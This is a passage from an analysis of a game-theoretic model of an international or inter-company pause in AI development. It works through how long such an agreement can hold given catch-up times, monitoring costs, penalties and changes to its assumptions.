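m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

Monitoring also has to cost each country no more than it gains from cooperation. If η is the cost of one unit of monitoring, m can be at most (C − R) / η. An agreement is therefore possible only when:

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η

With these payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan sets η at 27, so the right side is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The condition then holds only if w is at least 6.9 months, a threshold Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this threshold at month 18.9 of the pause. At month 24, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, so both would rather race and get 1.0.

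The table shows how the date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Catch-up time needed | Last month an agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
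| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.9 months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable to both sides. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until the 36-month pause is so close to its scheduled end that a side that cheats no longer has time to catch up. A treaty that limited new chips would also help, because growing computing power shortens the response window. Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would need several of these improvements or a better starting position.

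Monitoring that deters a rational government can still fail to stop a breakout. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating, so a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for at that point, its chance is 51%. Reducing that to 10% would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what each gains from cooperating. A government that is overconfident, or that values control of AI more than its rival realises, might well cheat anyway.

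### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

The decline in catch-up time follows from growing computing power, but month 18.9 depends on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan assumed and on a speed of AI development taken from an illustrative scenario. For example, if the leader expected 55% of the control over AI after a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last possible date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

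The most worrying test replaces the milder danger estimates in the payoffs with the scenario's own. A race then carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and at first the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race. An agreement becomes possible only after about six months of safety research have made the threat to restart believable, and it stops being possible at month 10.4. In a less dangerous scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately. The dates in the table are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how long a real treaty would last.

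It is also unclear whether overtaking a paused leader would be decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower pulls ahead. But it then has nobody to learn from, and the original leader is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Cheating benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to threaten the leader or sabotage its programme.

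The leader's time to respond shrinks with the follower's catch-up time, but Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing computing power shortened the follower's time too, the last date could fall to month 12.4. The model also leaves out false alarms, renegotiation and punishment in later rounds. False alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, while repeated dealings could make it easier. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when the monitoring condition holds.

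### Companies with shorter leads

AI companies are closer together than the two countries in Gan's main example. Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that several leading developers were probably a few months apart. Gan finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months using only its own research. That is shorter than the critical window, so an agreement could not start. If the monitoring cost were halved, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

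With a three-month lead, the same formula gives a catch-up time of about 2.6 months, and monitoring would have to cost less than 40% of Gan's baseline for an agreement to begin. When two rivals are exactly level, any secret progress immediately puts one of them ahead, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a company needed 12 months of secret progress to win, the agreement could last about a year, but if six months were enough, it could never start.

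Companies have two advantages that could offset their shorter leads. Monitoring them should be easier, because evaluators can work inside their offices and a domestic regulator can demand records. And discovering a violation too late for a rival to respond, which has no effect in Gan's game, can still lead to a fine or a ban on selling the model.

Suppose late penalties took away half of the 0.7 that a company gains by cheating. T would fall from 3.2 to 2.85, and the critical window would fall from 6.9 months to 3.8. That is short enough when a company needs 4.4 months to catch up. With a three-month lead, the penalties would have to remove about two-thirds of the gain. Companies that agree on a pause without such penalties would do better to commit for a few weeks at a time and renew only after evaluators confirm that everyone complied.
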